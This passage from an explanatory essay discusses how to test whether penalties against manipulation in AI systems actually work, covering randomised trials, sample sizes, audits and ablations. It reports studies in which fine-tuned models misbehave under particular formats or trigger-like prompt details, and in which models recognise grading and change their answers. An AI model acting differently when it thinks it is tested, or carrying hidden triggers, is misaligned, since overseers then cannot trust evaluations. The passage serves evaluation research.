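A penalty may only have taught the system to behave well on questions like those in the test. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can do well on standard tests and still misbehave often when asked to answer in a different format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on mixtures of harmless conversations and code with security flaws. Training on such code had earlier led models to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. In standard tests, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the model was asked to answer in the format of a piece of Python code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

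A harmless detail in a prompt can trigger misaligned answers. In another of their experiments, 20% of the training data consisted of recipes for poisonous fish dishes. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Neither experiment involved a penalty, and both deliberately trained models on harmful examples. Still, they give some reason to test a penalised system on prompts that resemble its training data as well as on unfamiliar ones. If manipulation is rare on both, it is less likely that the system has only learned to avoid manipulation in a particular test format.

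The settings should also give the system no sign that anyone is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised a stated grader preference as a test and changed their answers accordingly, which is one reason they taught the preference through documents instead. To adapt this method to penalties, researchers could train one copy of a finished assistant on documents stating that graders penalise manipulation, and another on documents stating that graders ignore it and users dislike it. A large difference in the copies' behaviour would suggest that the original assistant's restraint depended on being graded.

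Stronger optimisation, such as longer training, is a further test of a penalty, because a system may take time to find a way around it. In the counselling experiment, longer training strengthened the case for the penalties, because the unpenalised model fell further behind on the outside benchmark.

Finally, researchers can set the penalty's weight to zero and continue training. If manipulation returns, but not in copies that keep the penalty, the penalty was probably keeping it low. That result also makes it less likely that some other change during training caused the original fall. If manipulation stays low, the system may have permanently lost the tendency, or the further training may just not have produced it again. Either result is useful to a company that plans to keep updating its product, because a later version may have a weaker penalty or none.

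### Real users and sample sizes

To show that a penalty in a product protects people, the company has to test it on real users, not simulated ones, and assign them at random to a version with the penalty or one without it. Otherwise, the two groups might differ from the start. For example, people who choose a "less manipulative" setting may already be harder to influence. Comparing a month without the penalty to the next month with it has a similar weakness, since an election or a new competitor could also change behaviour.

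The versions also need to learn separately. If a recommender trains on clicks from both groups, the unpenalised version will affect the penalised one, and the measured difference will probably shrink. In a social network, one user's posts can reach people in the other group, so it may be better to assign whole communities to one version or the other.

The number of users required depends heavily on who is at risk. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation, the assistant manipulates 40% of them, and a penalty reduces this to 20%. It never manipulates anyone else. Among all users, the penalty then reduces manipulation from 0.8% of conversations to 0.4%. A standard formula gives the number of conversations each group needs, with one conversation per user:

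n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 is the rate without the penalty and p2 is the rate with it. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For all users, p1 is 0.008 and p2 is 0.004, so n is about 5,850. For susceptible users alone, the rates are 0.4 and 0.2, and n is about 79.

Even a test with 500 users in each group would be expected to find only about four manipulated users without the penalty and two with it. The company could truthfully report no significant difference, and a penalty that halved the harm would appear ineffective.

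Errors in judging conversations make a test on all users much harder. If the judge wrongly labels 5% of harmless conversations as manipulative, that test needs about 57,000 conversations per group. The test on susceptible users needs only 93 per group, because false alarms matter much less when real cases are common.

If 2% of the population is susceptible, the company would have to screen about 3,950 people to find 79 susceptible users, and it would have to do this before anyone uses the assigned version. It will also misclassify some people. If only half of those selected are susceptible, the rates are 0.2 and 0.1, and each group needs about 197 people, which is still far fewer than 5,850.

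These figures are for comparing two finished systems. Attributing the difference to the penalty still takes several training runs at each weight.

### The news assistant on trial

The news assistant's designers could train five versions at each of four manipulation weights, 0, 1, 2 and 4, and assign users to the 20 versions at random. The training score is the distance between a user's tastes now and her tastes a year ago. For a measure independent of that score, the designers could wait six months, then show each user a plain summary of how her reading has changed and ask whether she would like to undo the change. They could also occasionally show all users a list in random order, to measure how often the assistant's own ordering determines what they open.

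The table shows invented results for weights of 0 and 2:

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty, supporting result | Penalty, refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation score used in training | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Users who want to undo the change | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| Choices decided by the list's order | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Articles opened per week | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Users who want to undo the change, after further training without the penalty | 12% | 11% | 12% |

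The training score is the same in both penalised columns, so it can't be used to tell the two results apart. In the result that supports the penalty, regret halves, the assistant's ordering has no more influence than before, and people read almost as much. Regret also returns when the designers remove the penalty. The evidence would be stronger if the weights of 1 and 4 fitted the same pattern, and if new users in another country gave similar answers.

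A result would refute the claim that the penalty works if the score fell by the same amount but just as many users regretted the change, and the assistant determined more of their choices through the order of the list. The penalty would then have changed how the assistant influences people without making them any happier with the outcome.

Showing that a penalty doesn't work takes more users than showing that it does. Detecting a fall in regret from 12% to 6% takes about 350 users per group, while showing that regret is unchanged to within one percentage point takes about 8,100. Both figures ignore differences between training runs. A small trial that finds no significant difference therefore doesn't show that the penalty fails. The trial's designers should decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would justify the penalty, and recruit enough users to be able to rule out an effect of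 that size or larger.

### What the test costs, and what outsiders can do

The trial requires 20 times as much training, which might be acceptable for a small ranking model but not for a large language model. Other designs need less. A sweep over weights in a ranking formula needs no retraining. If the penalty applies only in a late stage of training, all the runs can share the earlier stages. Developers can also run the sweep on a smaller model, but the same penalty can affect two models very differently, as the Llama and Qwen results show.

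A thorough test can take a lot of work. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3, 144 in total, to cover three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of documents. They could do this because OpenAI took part and supplied unreleased versions of the model.

Few outsiders have that kind of access. An auditor who can only use the finished product can still measure how often it manipulates people in conversations the auditor designs, and whether it treats vulnerable users differently. With volunteers and a browser extension, an auditor can also randomise what people see, as researchers have done with feeds on YouTube and X. These methods can show that a product still manipulates its users, and so that whatever penalty its objective includes is insufficient.

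Outside audits can't show that a penalty is the reason a product behaves well, because nobody outside the company can set the penalty's weight to zero. A clean result also can't rule out rare harm. If an auditor finds no manipulation in 1,000 conversations chosen at random from real use, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate still extends to about 0.3%. At that rate, a product with a million conversations a day would have 3,000 manipulative ones. Auditors usually write their own test conversations instead, and those may not resemble real use.

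An auditor can do more with a model whose parameters are published, such as continue training it, or make two copies and teach them opposite things about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with the open model gpt-oss-120b. But the published parameters come from one training history, so the auditor still lacks the version that the developer would have got without the penalty.

A company could provide much of the evidence outsiders lack without revealing its code. It could train matched versions of a system with and without the penalty, then let an auditor test both without knowing which is which. The auditor would still have to trust the company that the versions differ only in the penalty, unless someone inspects the training records. Disclosing only the penalty's weight would give the auditor much less evidence.

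### The size of an effect is not the weight

An auditor might try to estimate the hidden weight from how much the behaviour changes when something is removed. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations*, tests a similar inference about models that predict people's choices. Researchers sometimes remove an input, such as the rewards a person received earlier, and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. If the predictions get only a little worse, researchers might conclude that the person paid little attention to rewards.

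Xie checked this with simulated decision-makers whose rule was known exactly. On each of 200 turns, they picked one of four options whose payoffs drifted over time. A weight from 0 to 1 set how much they relied on past rewards, as opposed to a tendency to repeat or avoid their last choice. Xie trained several models on these choices, then replaced each decision-maker's past rewards with someone else's. At a weight of 1, where only rewards mattered, prediction loss rose by the following amounts:

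| Predictor | Increase in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| The true decision rule | 2.067 |
| GRU, a small recurrent network | 0.458 |
| LLaMA, a fine-tuned language model | 0.194 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 0.084 |

The weight was the same in every row, but the effect varied by a factor of about 25. LLaMA predicted well when given the correct rewards, with a loss of 0.392, close to the true rule's 0.356. It could still make reasonable predictions with the wrong rewards because earlier choices contain a lot of information about which options had been giving high rewards.

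The result also depended on how Xie removed the reward information. When Xie trained a separate LLaMA model without any reward information, its loss was 0.475, only 0.083 higher than with rewards. Similarly, deleting a penalty from a finished ranking formula may give different results from retraining a system without the penalty.

Xie's study covers inputs to predictive models, not penalties, so its numbers don't apply here. Its reasoning does, because other parts of a system can also hide or exaggerate a penalty's effect. If the news assistant's override term already discourages the tactics that the manipulation term penalises, removing the manipulation term may change little, however large λm is. But in the three-policy example, a tiny increase in the weight removed most of the manipulation. A matched comparison therefore measures the penalty's effect on one system in one setting, and an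 auditor would have to see the objective to learn the weight.
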